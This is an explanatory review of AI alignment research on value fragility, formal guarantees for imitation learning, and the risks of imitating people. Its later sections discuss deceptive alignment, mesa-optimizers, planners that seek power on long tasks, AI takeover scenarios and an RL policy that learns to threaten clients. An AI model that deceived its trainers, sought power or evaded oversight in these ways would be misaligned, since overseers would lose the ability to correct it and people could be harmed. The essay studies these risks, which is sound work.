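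This goes further than showing that bad proxies exist, but the result depends on what the model assumes about the world. In the cases Marklund and colleagues have in mind, nearly all outcomes are close to worthless and the present is much better, so an agent with a random goal is almost certain to make things worse. They think the amount of information a proxy needs is impractically large. But a proxy could get some of that information from the text that developers use to train language models, and Marklund and colleagues' model doesn't show how much of it the text already contains.

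### What fragility depends on

The researcher Katja Grace doubts that fragility makes alignment as hard as people often suggest. Her first reason is that the standard examples involve someone writing a list of values and forgetting an item. Nobody would now use a list to specify a face for a machine. A written list might omit the nostrils, but a machine that has learned from many pictures of faces includes them without explicit instructions. Grace expects a learned model of human values to be similarly free of glaring omissions, though not perfect. She adds that even a written description might be quite close to human values if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

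This is a good reply to the examples about boredom and consciousness, but a weaker one to the thin spike, because a machine that produces typical faces isn't searching for whatever gets the highest score. One reader raised this problem, citing adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a trained network give a wrong answer. The reader thought a maximiser would look for similar faults in its model of morality.

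Grace's second reason is that an imperfect AI is most dangerous if it takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people can keep correcting them, it matters more whether people correct the errors faster than the systems gain power. Some corporations, political movements and individuals already have goals that conflict with most people's, and laws and social pressure keep them roughly in check. She isn't confident that this would work for AI, but regards it as an empirical question about which forces are stronger. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy partly supports her, since it shows that repeated correction can replace a complete description if each change is small and people can always stop the robot.

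Turner agrees that the difficulty of alignment doesn't follow from fragility alone, but he thinks Grace and her critics were arguing about an incompletely specified question. In his view, fragility measures how sensitive the value of the outcome is to changes in the goals of whoever is shaping the future, so it depends on who is optimising and how. The same slightly wrong goal might be disastrous in an AI that maximises it without limit and harmless in one that people can correct. People who agree about human values may therefore disagree about whether value is fragile, because some expect a single all-powerful maximiser, which would make it fragile, and others expect many limited systems, which wouldn't.

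A quantiliser, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, shows how much the method of optimisation can matter. Instead of taking the option with the highest score, it picks at random from, say, the top 1%, so it usually passes over the best options. But if the proxy greatly overrates one option in a million, this quantiliser chooses an overrated option only once in 10,000 choices, while a maximiser that considers every option is certain to choose one. Cross and colleagues recommend research on such designs for this reason.

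Turner also praises a comment in which Steven Byrnes suggested that an AI that respected people's wish to stay in control would ask before doing anything drastic. Human values would then continue to shape the future through the AI, even if it understood them imperfectly. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's original claim, which is about futures that human values don't shape.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that the problem lies in the word "slightly", because whether two goals are close depends on how one measures distance. Goals that look alike in terms of human concepts may be far apart in an AI's internal representation of the world, and nobody knows which measure is relevant or how to write it down. In the two-goods example, replacing $a^{0.5}b^{0.5}$ with $0.5a+0.5b$ looks like a small change, since both formulas give the goods equal weight. But the second formula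 gives the same value to every split that uses 100 units, including those that are worthless under the first.

Wentworth prefers to keep the question about values separate from predictions about AI. He proposes asking which measures of distance make human values fragile, and then finding out which one applies in a given scenario. He sketches how this might work near the best possible state of the world, where some changes matter a lot to people and others hardly at all. If an AI with a slightly wrong goal can change only things that hardly matter, the outcome will still be nearly as good as possible. He and Turner largely came to agree on this way of posing the question, although Turner wasn't sure there were good theorems to find.

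### One person's values by another's standards

In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what the fragility argument implies about people. In the closest thing to a formal argument he has seen, a slightly wrong goal agrees with the right one in familiar situations, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger range of possibilities, where the two no longer agree. Judged by the right goal, the state that is best by the wrong one should then be no better than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing to anyone.

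This argument should also apply to two people whose values differ slightly, since nothing in it is specific to machines. Carlsmith has friends who would happily repeat the best experience forever, or live in a simulation that made them feel fulfilled. Yudkowsky considers both futures worthless. Carlsmith also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to railway lines that share a track through familiar cases and then diverge. For example, classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians agree about most everyday questions. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, would prefer it to be empty.

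Someone who accepts the argument in full must conclude that almost everyone else's values would be disastrous by that person's own standards. Their own future values might be too, since reading a book or falling in love could change them. The only safe ruler would be themselves as they are now. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, though it isn't false just because it is unattractive. Anyone who does hold it has a reason to oppose giving any single person, as well as any AI, the power to optimise the whole future.

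Most people would probably reject the conclusion, because they expect a future designed by a kind stranger to be good. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create something far better than a universe of paperclips. If so, slightly different values don't always lead to worthless outcomes, and anyone who thinks they would with AI has to explain why AI is different. One answer is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended.

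Another answer is that people mostly care about the same things and disagree about how much each one matters. In the two-goods example, a person who would choose 60 and 40 gives someone who prefers 50 and 50 an outcome worth 96% of the best. A person who cares only about $a$ gives them an outcome worth nothing to them. If this is why people could live with one another's futures, an AI's errors would be tolerable if they were like ordinary disagreements about priorities, but dangerous if they were like leaving out a value. This answer is only partial, because some people seem to lack values that others consider essential, such as contact with reality.

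In later work, Carlsmith adds that values often stop being fragile if an agent cares even a little about how things go by other people's standards. An AI that kept most of the universe for its own purposes but set aside one galaxy for humanity would leave people with far more than they have now, however strange its other goals were.

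## Theorems on what it takes to imitate a demonstrator

An AI that imitates people only has to predict what the demonstrator would do, which looks like an ordinary prediction problem. It doesn't need a description of human values or a way to separate people's goals from their mistakes.

The usual theory of prediction assumes that a program's answers don't affect the examples it gets next. A program that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph. But an imitator acts on its predictions. If it steers a car slightly too far to the left, its view of the road differs from the one the demonstrator would have had. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from the verge, and the imitator is more likely to make another mistake there. Similarly, each word a language model writes becomes part of the text from which it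 predicts the next. If a model continuing the dieter's diary writes one odd entry, it then has to continue a diary that the dieter would not have written.

### How errors build up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that the imitator departs from the demonstrator's action with probability $\varepsilon$, on average, in the situations the demonstrator meets, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

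$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the imitator's expected total cost over $T$ steps and $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the extra cost can be as high as 100, which allows a mistake at every step. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be at most $T\varepsilon$, or one mistake.

Suppose the car has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step, and the imitator never finds its way back. On average, the car will spend about 37 of the 100 steps off the road. That is well below the bound of 100, but the bound grows at the right rate, because when the error rate is very small, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the time off the road.

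Ross and colleagues also show that the loss grows only in proportion to $T$ under two conditions. The imitator's error rate must be $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, and the demonstrator must be able to recover from any single mistake with a total loss of no more than $u$. The extra loss is then at most $uT\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, this bound is 1 if a good driver could get back on the road quickly enough that each mistake adds a loss of 1, and 5 if each mistake adds 5. If the road runs along a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

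### Asking the demonstrator

To make few errors in the situations it reaches, an imitator needs data on what the demonstrator would do in them. Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) to collect this data. The demonstrator first performs the task, and the imitator learns from the recording. The imitator then performs the task itself while the demonstrator labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The programmer adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains the imitator on all of it, and repeats the process. After roughly $uT$ rounds, the cost of at least one of the resulting policies exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the lowest average error that any policy available to the imitator could have achieved on the situations the imitator visited.

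The algorithm outperformed earlier methods in a racing game, where a person supplied the labels, and in Super Mario Bros., where a planning program did. Games suit it because a crash does no harm and the next attempt starts over. On a real road, the imitator would have to make real mistakes to learn how to correct them.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain copying often does better than the quadratic bound suggests. For years, many researchers had taken that bound as a reason to expect querying to beat plain copying. The paper analyses training with the logarithmic loss, which developers also use to pretrain language models. At each step, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to the demonstrator's action. Over a run, these penalties add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole run, so training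 favours policies that make entire demonstrations likely.

Their proof counts how many runs contain a departure from the demonstrator, instead of how many steps do. Suppose that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. The imitator and demonstrator then follow the same path until the imitator first departs from it, so the chance of a departure somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. This means that demonstrations alone can show how often the imitator will go wrong. And a run that contains a departure can lose at most $R$, the most that any run can be worth. With $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, the expected loss is at most

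$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of steps doesn't appear. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the loss below 1% of $R$, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which takes the error rate per step as given. An imitator that errs on 1% of steps will still depart from the demonstrator in 63% of runs of 100 steps. Foster and colleagues add that the number of demonstrations needed to make such departures rare does not have to increase with the length of the run.

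It does increase if the imitator learns a separate policy for each step, and querying can then help again. Demonstrators who act partly at random, as people seem to, are also harder to copy. Halving the loss can then take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Even when one policy covers every step, querying helps in some cases. For example, the demonstrator's first move may be very complicated, while any mistake in it is easy to correct on the second move. An imitator that can query the demonstrator then needs to learn only the correction.

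Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to copy other networks. When the task was to make a simulated stick figure walk or to play the Atari game Beamrider, longer runs didn't noticeably increase the share of the achievable reward that the imitator lost. Longer sequences did increase it when the imitator had to close a series of brackets in the right order, apparently because the demonstrator itself had to be more complex. These imitators had the same architecture as their demonstrators, so they were capable of matching them exactly, which usually isn't guaranteed when the demonstrator is a person.

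### When the imitator can't match the demonstrator

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors caused by poor optimisation, by too few demonstrations, and by the imitator's inability to represent the demonstrator's policy. More data and computing power can fix the first two but not the third, which the paper calls misspecification. For example, a self-driving car may be unable to read the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction. Physical differences can also cause misspecification, since a humanoid robot has different joints from a person, and even two robots of the same model wear differently.

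Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that misspecification also affects language models, because a model of limited size can't represent every pattern in internet text. They prove that next-token prediction can then choose a model whose error grows with the length of the text, even though a much better model is available.

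In an invented example, a clerk writes standard replies of 1,000 words, nearly always in English but one time in 10,000 in Welsh. Model A reproduces the English replies perfectly but gives each correct word in a Welsh reply a 1 in 1,000 chance. Model B can write both languages but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting each word wrong. The average logarithmic loss per reply is about 0.69 for A, all of it from the Welsh replies, and about 0.50 for B. Training to minimise this loss therefore selects B, although 39% of its replies contain a mistake and almost none of A's do.

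In principle, the data contain enough information to avoid compounding errors. A method that compares models on whole sequences can get within a constant factor of the best available model, but it requires optimisation that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up errors word by word can do worse than the best model by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the text. The same is true of the objectives that querying algorithms use. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better in general, even for a simple class of models. These are worst-case results, and a model that represents its demonstrators nearly perfectly in a stricter sense can still avoid the growth. But they show that compounding errors can persist however much text developers collect.

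When some mistakes are unavoidable, the imitator should make the least harmful ones, but it can't tell which those are from demonstrations alone. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore have it practise in the environment. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator does much better than the current imitator, then trains the imitator on that reward. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, but it doesn't need to identify the demonstrator's true reward, because it aims for a policy that does nearly as well as the demonstrator under every reward in a given set.

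To save time, earlier versions of this method started each practice attempt from a situation in the demonstrations. This can fail if the imitator could never have reached that situation. For example, a robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not get halfway. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that including starting points the imitator could reach by following a good policy within its abilities helps, and they suggest finding some of these in recordings of imperfect robots. They also give a condition under which their algorithm avoids quadratic growth in errors even when the imitator can't match the demonstrator. But the imitator still has to practise, which means trying things that might go wrong.

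### An imitator for a world that never resets

Ross and colleagues assume that the learner can start again from an identical situation, as does the other formal work on imitation reviewed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). But an imitator that answers a sales representative's email, for example, can't restart a relationship with a client it has offended, and nobody could write a simulation that anticipates everything clients might need. Cohen and colleagues prove results for an imitator that runs continuously without restarting and has no separate training period. The demonstrator's actions and the world's responses may both depend on the entire history in any way.

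The imitator begins with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that gave the action a high probability gain weight. At every step it then does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a leading set. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number the programmer chooses.
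2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the leading set gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator, who chooses the action instead.

Suppose such an imitator answers the dieter's dinner invitations. It has two models, A with weight 0.6 and B with weight 0.4. Since $\alpha$ is 0.1, both are in the leading set. All the numbers are invented.

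| Reply | Model A | Model B | Imitator, acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Decline | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Suggest another evening | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ask the dieter | | | 0.3 |

If the dieter is asked and declines, the weight of model A rises from 0.6 to about 0.72. If A is correct, the overall chance that the invitation is accepted at this step is $0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.26$, compared with 0.2 if the dieter answered every invitation personally. In general, as long as the true model is in the leading set, the probability of any action is at most the demonstrator's probability of taking it multiplied by one plus the probability of asking, which is 1.3 here. If any leading model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it without asking.

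### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues' first theorem limits how often the imitator asks. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking at step $t$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions, and $w$ the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Since the total is finite, the probability of asking must fall towards zero, but the questions may never stop. For instance, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ would satisfy the theorem and still lead to infinitely many questions.

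An imitator that rarely asks is useful only if it also acts like the demonstrator. The true model stays in the leading set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$ (Theorem 2), which is 99.9% if $\alpha$ is a thousandth of $w$. If it does, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's (Theorem 3).

The last two theorems concern the course of events and require what Cohen and colleagues call a fair setting, in which neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to an action differently depending on who chose it. Theorem 4 bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between what happens under the imitator and what would have happened under the demonstrator. The total difference over $t$ steps grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, so the average per step falls to zero.

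Theorem 5 limits how likely a bad event, such as losing a client, can be with the imitator in charge, provided the event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The limit approaches zero as the demonstrator's probability does. It applies when the true model stays in the leading set, so the total risk also includes the small chance from Theorem 2 that the model drops out. Unlike the earlier bounds, the theorem doesn't assume a limit on how bad a single step can be. Cohen and colleagues argue that this matters because people tend to keep the worst events very rare. Raising the chance of an event from one in a billion to 1% may be far more serious than raising it from 1% to 2%, but the two changes count about equally in an average error rate.

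### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant, an employee specifies whether it should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and an interior that looks good on Instagram. She says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Three clients and four features give twelve probabilities, each with three possible values, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, models of the employee. A client quits once the record of recommendations fits some other pattern more than 100 times better than the one the client wants, so a client who insists on a Michelin star quits after a single restaurant without one.

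In 20 runs of 32,768 steps with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked the employee about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. Clients wanted a restaurant on only three-eighths of the steps, so it asked on about 4% of the steps that required a decision. It was still cautious after 1,000 steps, when the best-supported model gave one combination of features for the second client a probability of 0.22. Other models in the leading set gave it between 0.11 and 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest figure, 0.11.

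The theorems don't explain this good performance. If every model starts with equal weight, Theorem 1 limits the sum of the cubed probabilities to about $2\times10^{50}$, but 32,768 probabilities can't add up to more than 32,768 anyway. Theorem 5 is even weaker. With these numbers, its limit falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the employee is less than about $10^{-2.7\times10^{19}}$, so it guarantees nothing about a one-in-a-billion event. This is partly because the factor of one plus the probability of asking applies at every step. Ten steps like the one in the dinner example could make an event almost 14 times as likely.

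The guarantee is much stronger for things the employee would never do. If she always picks a starred restaurant for a certain client, the true model assigns zero probability to starless ones, and the imitator can't recommend one while that model remains in the leading set. With these settings, the probability that the true model ever drops out of the set is at most about five in a billion.

### How realistic the assumptions are

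All five theorems assume that one of the models is exactly right. In theory the list could include every computer program that runs within a certain time limit, which would cover any demonstrator that such a program can describe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in practice no model will match a person exactly. The imitator may therefore stop asking while it is still wrong. Suppose a client of the travel agency wants a Michelin star on nine nights out of ten. The first time the employee leaves out the star, she rules out every model with a probability of 1, and after that the evidence favours 2/3 over 1/3. The imitator eventually settles on 2/3 and stops asking because its leading models agree. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that an imitator would still be safe if the best available model gave bad events a low probability, but they haven't proved it.

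The programmer must also choose an $\alpha$ well below the true model's prior weight $w$, without knowing which model is true. Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating $w$, which could be extremely small for a person. Under the standard simplicity prior, a program of 1,000 bits has a weight of about $10^{-301}$, and one as long as the 6.1 billion bits of the human genome has a weight of about $10^{-1.8\text{ billion}}$. Because $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, the limit on the number of questions grows with at least the fourth power of $1/w$.

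One remedy is to have the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while before it acts, and then start from the updated weights. If half of the models confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true model's weight doubles with each step. But this works poorly against models that agree with the demonstrator for a long time and then differ, because the imitator can't rule out such a model until it differs.

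A time limit on the programs makes the rule computable in principle, but there would still be far too many programs to run. The travel agency example is manageable because its half a million models are combinations of twelve separate probabilities. A practical version of the rule might train several neural networks and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Menda and colleagues (2019) in which an imitator of this kind was more robust. But a few networks trained on the same data may share the same mistake, and the theorems don't cover such imitators.

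The demonstrator also has to remain available. Questions become rare but can come at any time, and the environment has to pause until the demonstrator answers. Waiting is reasonable when choosing a restaurant but not when a car is about to hit something. Fairness may fail too, for example if clients respond differently once they learn that a machine writes some of the emails.

Finally, the demonstrator has to behave acceptably. The theorems limit how far the imitator departs from the demonstrator, so they don't rule out bad things the demonstrator does often. A successful imitator of the weak-willed dieter will take the cake on 73% of evenings. The theorems also stop applying if developers change the imitator's behaviour with reinforcement learning, as they do when turning a base model into a chatbot.

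## Arguments about the risks and limits of imitating people

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, base their case for imitation on the idea that an exact copy of a decent person would do nothing that the person wouldn't do. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be extremely bad at imitating people in both respects. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They think regulators can safely treat the two differently.

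Michael Cohen had earlier suggested a use for such imitators in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). He imagined a group of happy, cooperative people in a house with a computer. Researchers show them images, videos and files, record every keystroke, and train a program to respond as the group would. They then stop updating the program and run many copies of it, each working much faster than a person. Cohen asked whether enough copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

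### Predicting people and being a person

Developers train a base model to predict what people write. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text is harder than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list could pick 101 and 103, multiply them and write down 10,403. A model reading the page sees 10,403 first and has to find the factors before they appear. With primes of several hundred digits, anyone with a computer can make the list, but nobody has a practical way to predict the factors. Similarly, scientists writing up an experiment only have to report what happened, while the model has to predict the results. And an actress who correctly predicted all the dieter's lapses could play the part without being weak-willed herself.

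Yudkowsky concludes that the training task doesn't limit models to human ability, and that it would be surprising if models came to think like people. The second conclusion matters more for safety, because a system that thinks in an inhuman way might resemble people only in situations like those in its training data.

A commenter on the article accepts that the task has no human ceiling but disputes what this implies about how models think. Human brains also learn partly by predicting their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either, since it includes predicting the readings of a particle collider. People and models differ instead in their data, structure and limits on computing power. Both have to use their limited resources where they reduce error most. Reproducing the reasoning behind someone's systematic mistakes is often the most efficient way to predict them, while random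 mistakes aren't worth the effort. A limited model might therefore think like a person about some things and very differently about others.

Another commenter compared the task to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a program can win a third of its games without being able to break codes. Similarly, we can infer little about a model that is far from perfect from the difficulty of perfect prediction. The commenter suggested asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then to predict a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same story. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful human reasoning.

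A third view appeared in September 2022, when a writer known as Janus described base models as simulators. On this account, a model continues a text much as the laws of physics continue a state of the world, with no goal of its own and without trying to answer questions. Janus describes a user who got a poor answer from a model, asked how a super-smart AI would answer, and got a better one, because the model was now simulating a cleverer character. The characters can have goals even if the simulator has none, so a model that simulates a decent person is reassuring only while it keeps simulating that person.

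In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the training task doesn't settle what a system is. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and their brains learn largely by predicting sensations, but someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction or predicting sensations. He describes Anthropic research which found that Claude predicts where a line of text will break by representing positions in the line as helices in a six-dimensional space and comparing them by rotating the helices. Nobody could have worked that out from knowing that Claude was trained to predict tokens. Alexander is answering people who dismiss language models as mere predictors, but his argument also counts against inferring from the training task that a model must be a harmless simulator, or must be alien.

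### How capable an imitator can be

If an imitator is safe because it does only what people would do, it may also be no more capable than they are. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose prompting language models to predict human work, such as what a researcher will have written a year from now. They warn that asking for something beyond human ability makes the model predict an AI's work instead.

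Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a document having an AI author, and a user asks for a proof that one in ten AIs but only one in a million human authors could write. By Bayes' rule, the author is then about 100 times more likely to be an AI than a person, so the model will imitate an AI, which may be malicious. If one in ten human authors could also write the proof, the probability of an AI author would stay at 1 in 1,000.

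Cohen and Hutter respond to a similar worry, which they attribute to the writer Gwern Branwen, that a model might continue its own recent output as if it were the opening of a story about a superintelligence. They reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that would actually take over the world, so a good imitator of that author wouldn't either. This argument works if people wrote all the training text, but it is less convincing for a model that has also learned from the output of AI systems, or that predicts capable ones will exist.

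Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend staying below a level they call "max human", meaning the most a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. They hope this would be enough to help make the next generation of AI safe, but acknowledge that it isn't a permanent solution. Another drawback is that a model that predicts a helpful person will claim to be human when users ask. It may also break up a long problem in a way that suits people but not its own strengths.

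Accurately imitating people may also be harder than building a dangerous agent, so someone could build the agent first. A commenter on Cohen's post argued that an imitator has to reproduce many human quirks that are irrelevant to its work, whereas a reinforcement learner needs to model people only as closely as its goal requires. Cohen replied that an imitator needs to model people only in the situations they will face, and that an agent trying to take over the world would also need a good model of human strategy. But he granted that reinforcement learning needs much less data than imitation does for a task like chess.

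A frozen copy also can't keep learning for years as a person can. Developers could let it learn from its own experience, but it might then stop acting like the person.

However, a good enough predictor could outperform people by continuing their text whenever they write the question after they know the answer. In Yudkowsky's list of primes, for example, the writer knew the factors before multiplying them, so a model that could predict the list would be able to factor numbers that no person could.

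Models can also outperform the people they copy by combining them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They prove that sampling at a low temperature can produce this effect. The temperature $\tau$ is a setting that changes how a model picks from its predictions:

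$$P_\tau(a) = \frac{P(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{b} P(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of $\tau = 1$, the model picks each move with the probability it predicts for it, and lower temperatures favour the most likely moves. Suppose three players face the same three positions, and each makes a mistake in a different one. A model trained on all of them gives the right move a probability of 2/3 in every position, so at $\tau = 1$ it is right two-thirds of the time, just as each player is. At $\tau = 0.5$ it picks the right move 80% of the time, and this rises to 100% as $\tau$ approaches zero, because the model is in effect taking a majority vote of the players.

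A majority vote removes only the mistakes that most people don't make. If a model copies the dieter who takes the cake on 73% of evenings, lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes it take the cake on 88%. The model then no longer acts as the dieter would, so the argument that a faithful copy is safe doesn't apply to it either.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this averaging out of errors skill denoising. They distinguish it from skill selection, in which a model relies on whichever expert is good at the question, and skill generalization, in which it does what none of the experts could. Using simulated experts with different areas of knowledge, they found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model outperform the experts it learns from.

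### Human faults on a larger scale

An AI that imitates a person also copies that person's faults. Developers can choose carefully whom the AI imitates, as Cohen suggests, but even rare faults matter when the AI makes many decisions. If a person would do something disastrous once in a million decisions, a perfect copy that makes ten million decisions a day will do it about ten times a day.

Commenters on Cohen's post also worried that people are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so copies of them wouldn't be either. Recordings of contented people answering questions in a house give little evidence of what they would do if they had great power or discovered they were copies. Even an imitator that correctly worked out what they would do in those situations might behave badly.

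Cohen thinks the operators could keep control by giving the copies tasks that people can do and incentives to do them. Happy copies would have to be very unlike people to organise a rebellion against everyone's interests. He also argues that moderate errors about human values are less dangerous in an imitator than in a reinforcement learner. A copy that cared nothing for human life would be a very inaccurate model of a person, and training should correct an error that large.

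This is persuasive for copies that do ordinary office work. But Cohen proposed using copies to stop the whole world from building dangerous AI, and none of the people in the house would have done anything like that. The historical record that Cohen and Hutter cite is also less reassuring for large numbers of fast copies. Some rulers have tried to conquer as much of the world as they could, and they failed partly because one person can do only so much. A million exact copies of a person, running at high speed, would have that person's ambitions without the same limits.

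### Aims that training might not reveal

The arguments so far assume that the imitator is a good copy, but training could produce a system that only looks like one. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) points out that a trained network might run its own optimisation process, for example by predicting the results of various plans and searching for one that scores well on an internal objective. Researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer.

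David Krueger argues that imitation is especially likely to produce one. People plan, so a flexible model that prefers simple explanations should learn to plan to predict their decisions. But it probably won't learn their planning process exactly. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), he gives the example of a person who plans over a limited period and an AI that infers the same process without the limit.

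Suppose the person never looks more than a week ahead. On any task that ends within a week, a planner with no such limit could act in exactly the same way. If all the demonstrations are of such tasks, they can't be used to tell the two planners apart, and the one without a limit may be simpler to describe. On a year-long task, that planner might start by acquiring money and influence. Krueger adds that the mistakes might be harmless, and that he is very uncertain how much the problem matters.

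Krueger and Cohen discussed this under Cohen's post. Cohen argued that the data would immediately rule out the hypothesis that a person is a superhuman planner, whatever the planner's goal, because such a planner would do drastic things like taking over the world, which the demonstrators never do. Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive, because neural networks don't consider every hypothesis at once. A network might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the human limits on planning, and it could be dangerous in between.

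In their later paper, Cohen and Hutter reply that if a small change to a model would explain the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make it. That deals with the dangerous period, provided that developers don't use the system until training has ended. It doesn't help with the week-long planner if the demonstrations contain nothing that would favour the change. The defence then depends on Cohen's original argument, which works only if a planner without limits would have shown itself somewhere in a large and varied record of human behaviour. This seems likely for a planner that always seeks power, but less so for one that seeks it only when a task is long enough to make it worthwhile.

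More troublingly, part of the network might imitate people during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own aims once people start to use the network. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter note that the examples in *Risks from Learned Optimization* concern reinforcement learning, and they give two reasons to doubt that deceptive alignment would happen in an imitator.

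One argument is that the deceptive part would need to model its choices as affecting a computer on Earth, and itself as still existing after the next training step. During training, however, its choices affect only the computation that produces a prediction, so a part that modelled only that computation would do just as well and would be simpler. This argument may be weaker for language models, which can read about how developers train them. Cohen and Hutter would answer that having information about the world is different from having a model of how one's own choices change it.

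Cohen and Hutter's other reason is that the deceptive part would contribute nothing useful. Another part of the network must be calculating what a person would do, and the deceptive part only has to approve the result. Training should therefore gradually replace the deceptive part with something useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that some network designs complicate it, for example if both parts share parameters.

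They use related arguments against the claim that an imitator is dangerous simply because it can plan. To predict how a person would manufacture computers, a model may have to work out which emails the person would send, but it can do this without sending them.

Hubinger and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They expect any competent predictor to plan how it uses its own computing power, and they think training could plausibly produce a deceptive agent. But they consider prediction the easiest goal they know of to instil reliably, because it is so simple.

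### Reinforcement learning on top of an imitator

All of these arguments concern systems that only imitate. Developers usually go on to train a base model with reinforcement learning, and they try to keep it close to the base model by penalising changes in its behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, described this as standard for leading language models at the time. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and a base policy $b$, it is

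$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}$$

and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. If $b$ were a trusted person, the penalty would be a strong safeguard. Doing anything the person would never do would make the divergence infinite.

But $b$ is only an imitation of the person, and the order of the two policies in the formula matters. Suppose an employee would never threaten a client, even a very angry one. The imitator's training data has no clients this angry, so it can't rule out a threat and gives one a probability of 1%. This is still a good imitation, since the divergence of the employee from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. Suppose also that threats bring in money, and reinforcement learning produces a policy that always threatens the angry client. Its divergence from the imitator is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, which a developer might well allow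 over a whole conversation, but its divergence from the employee is infinite.

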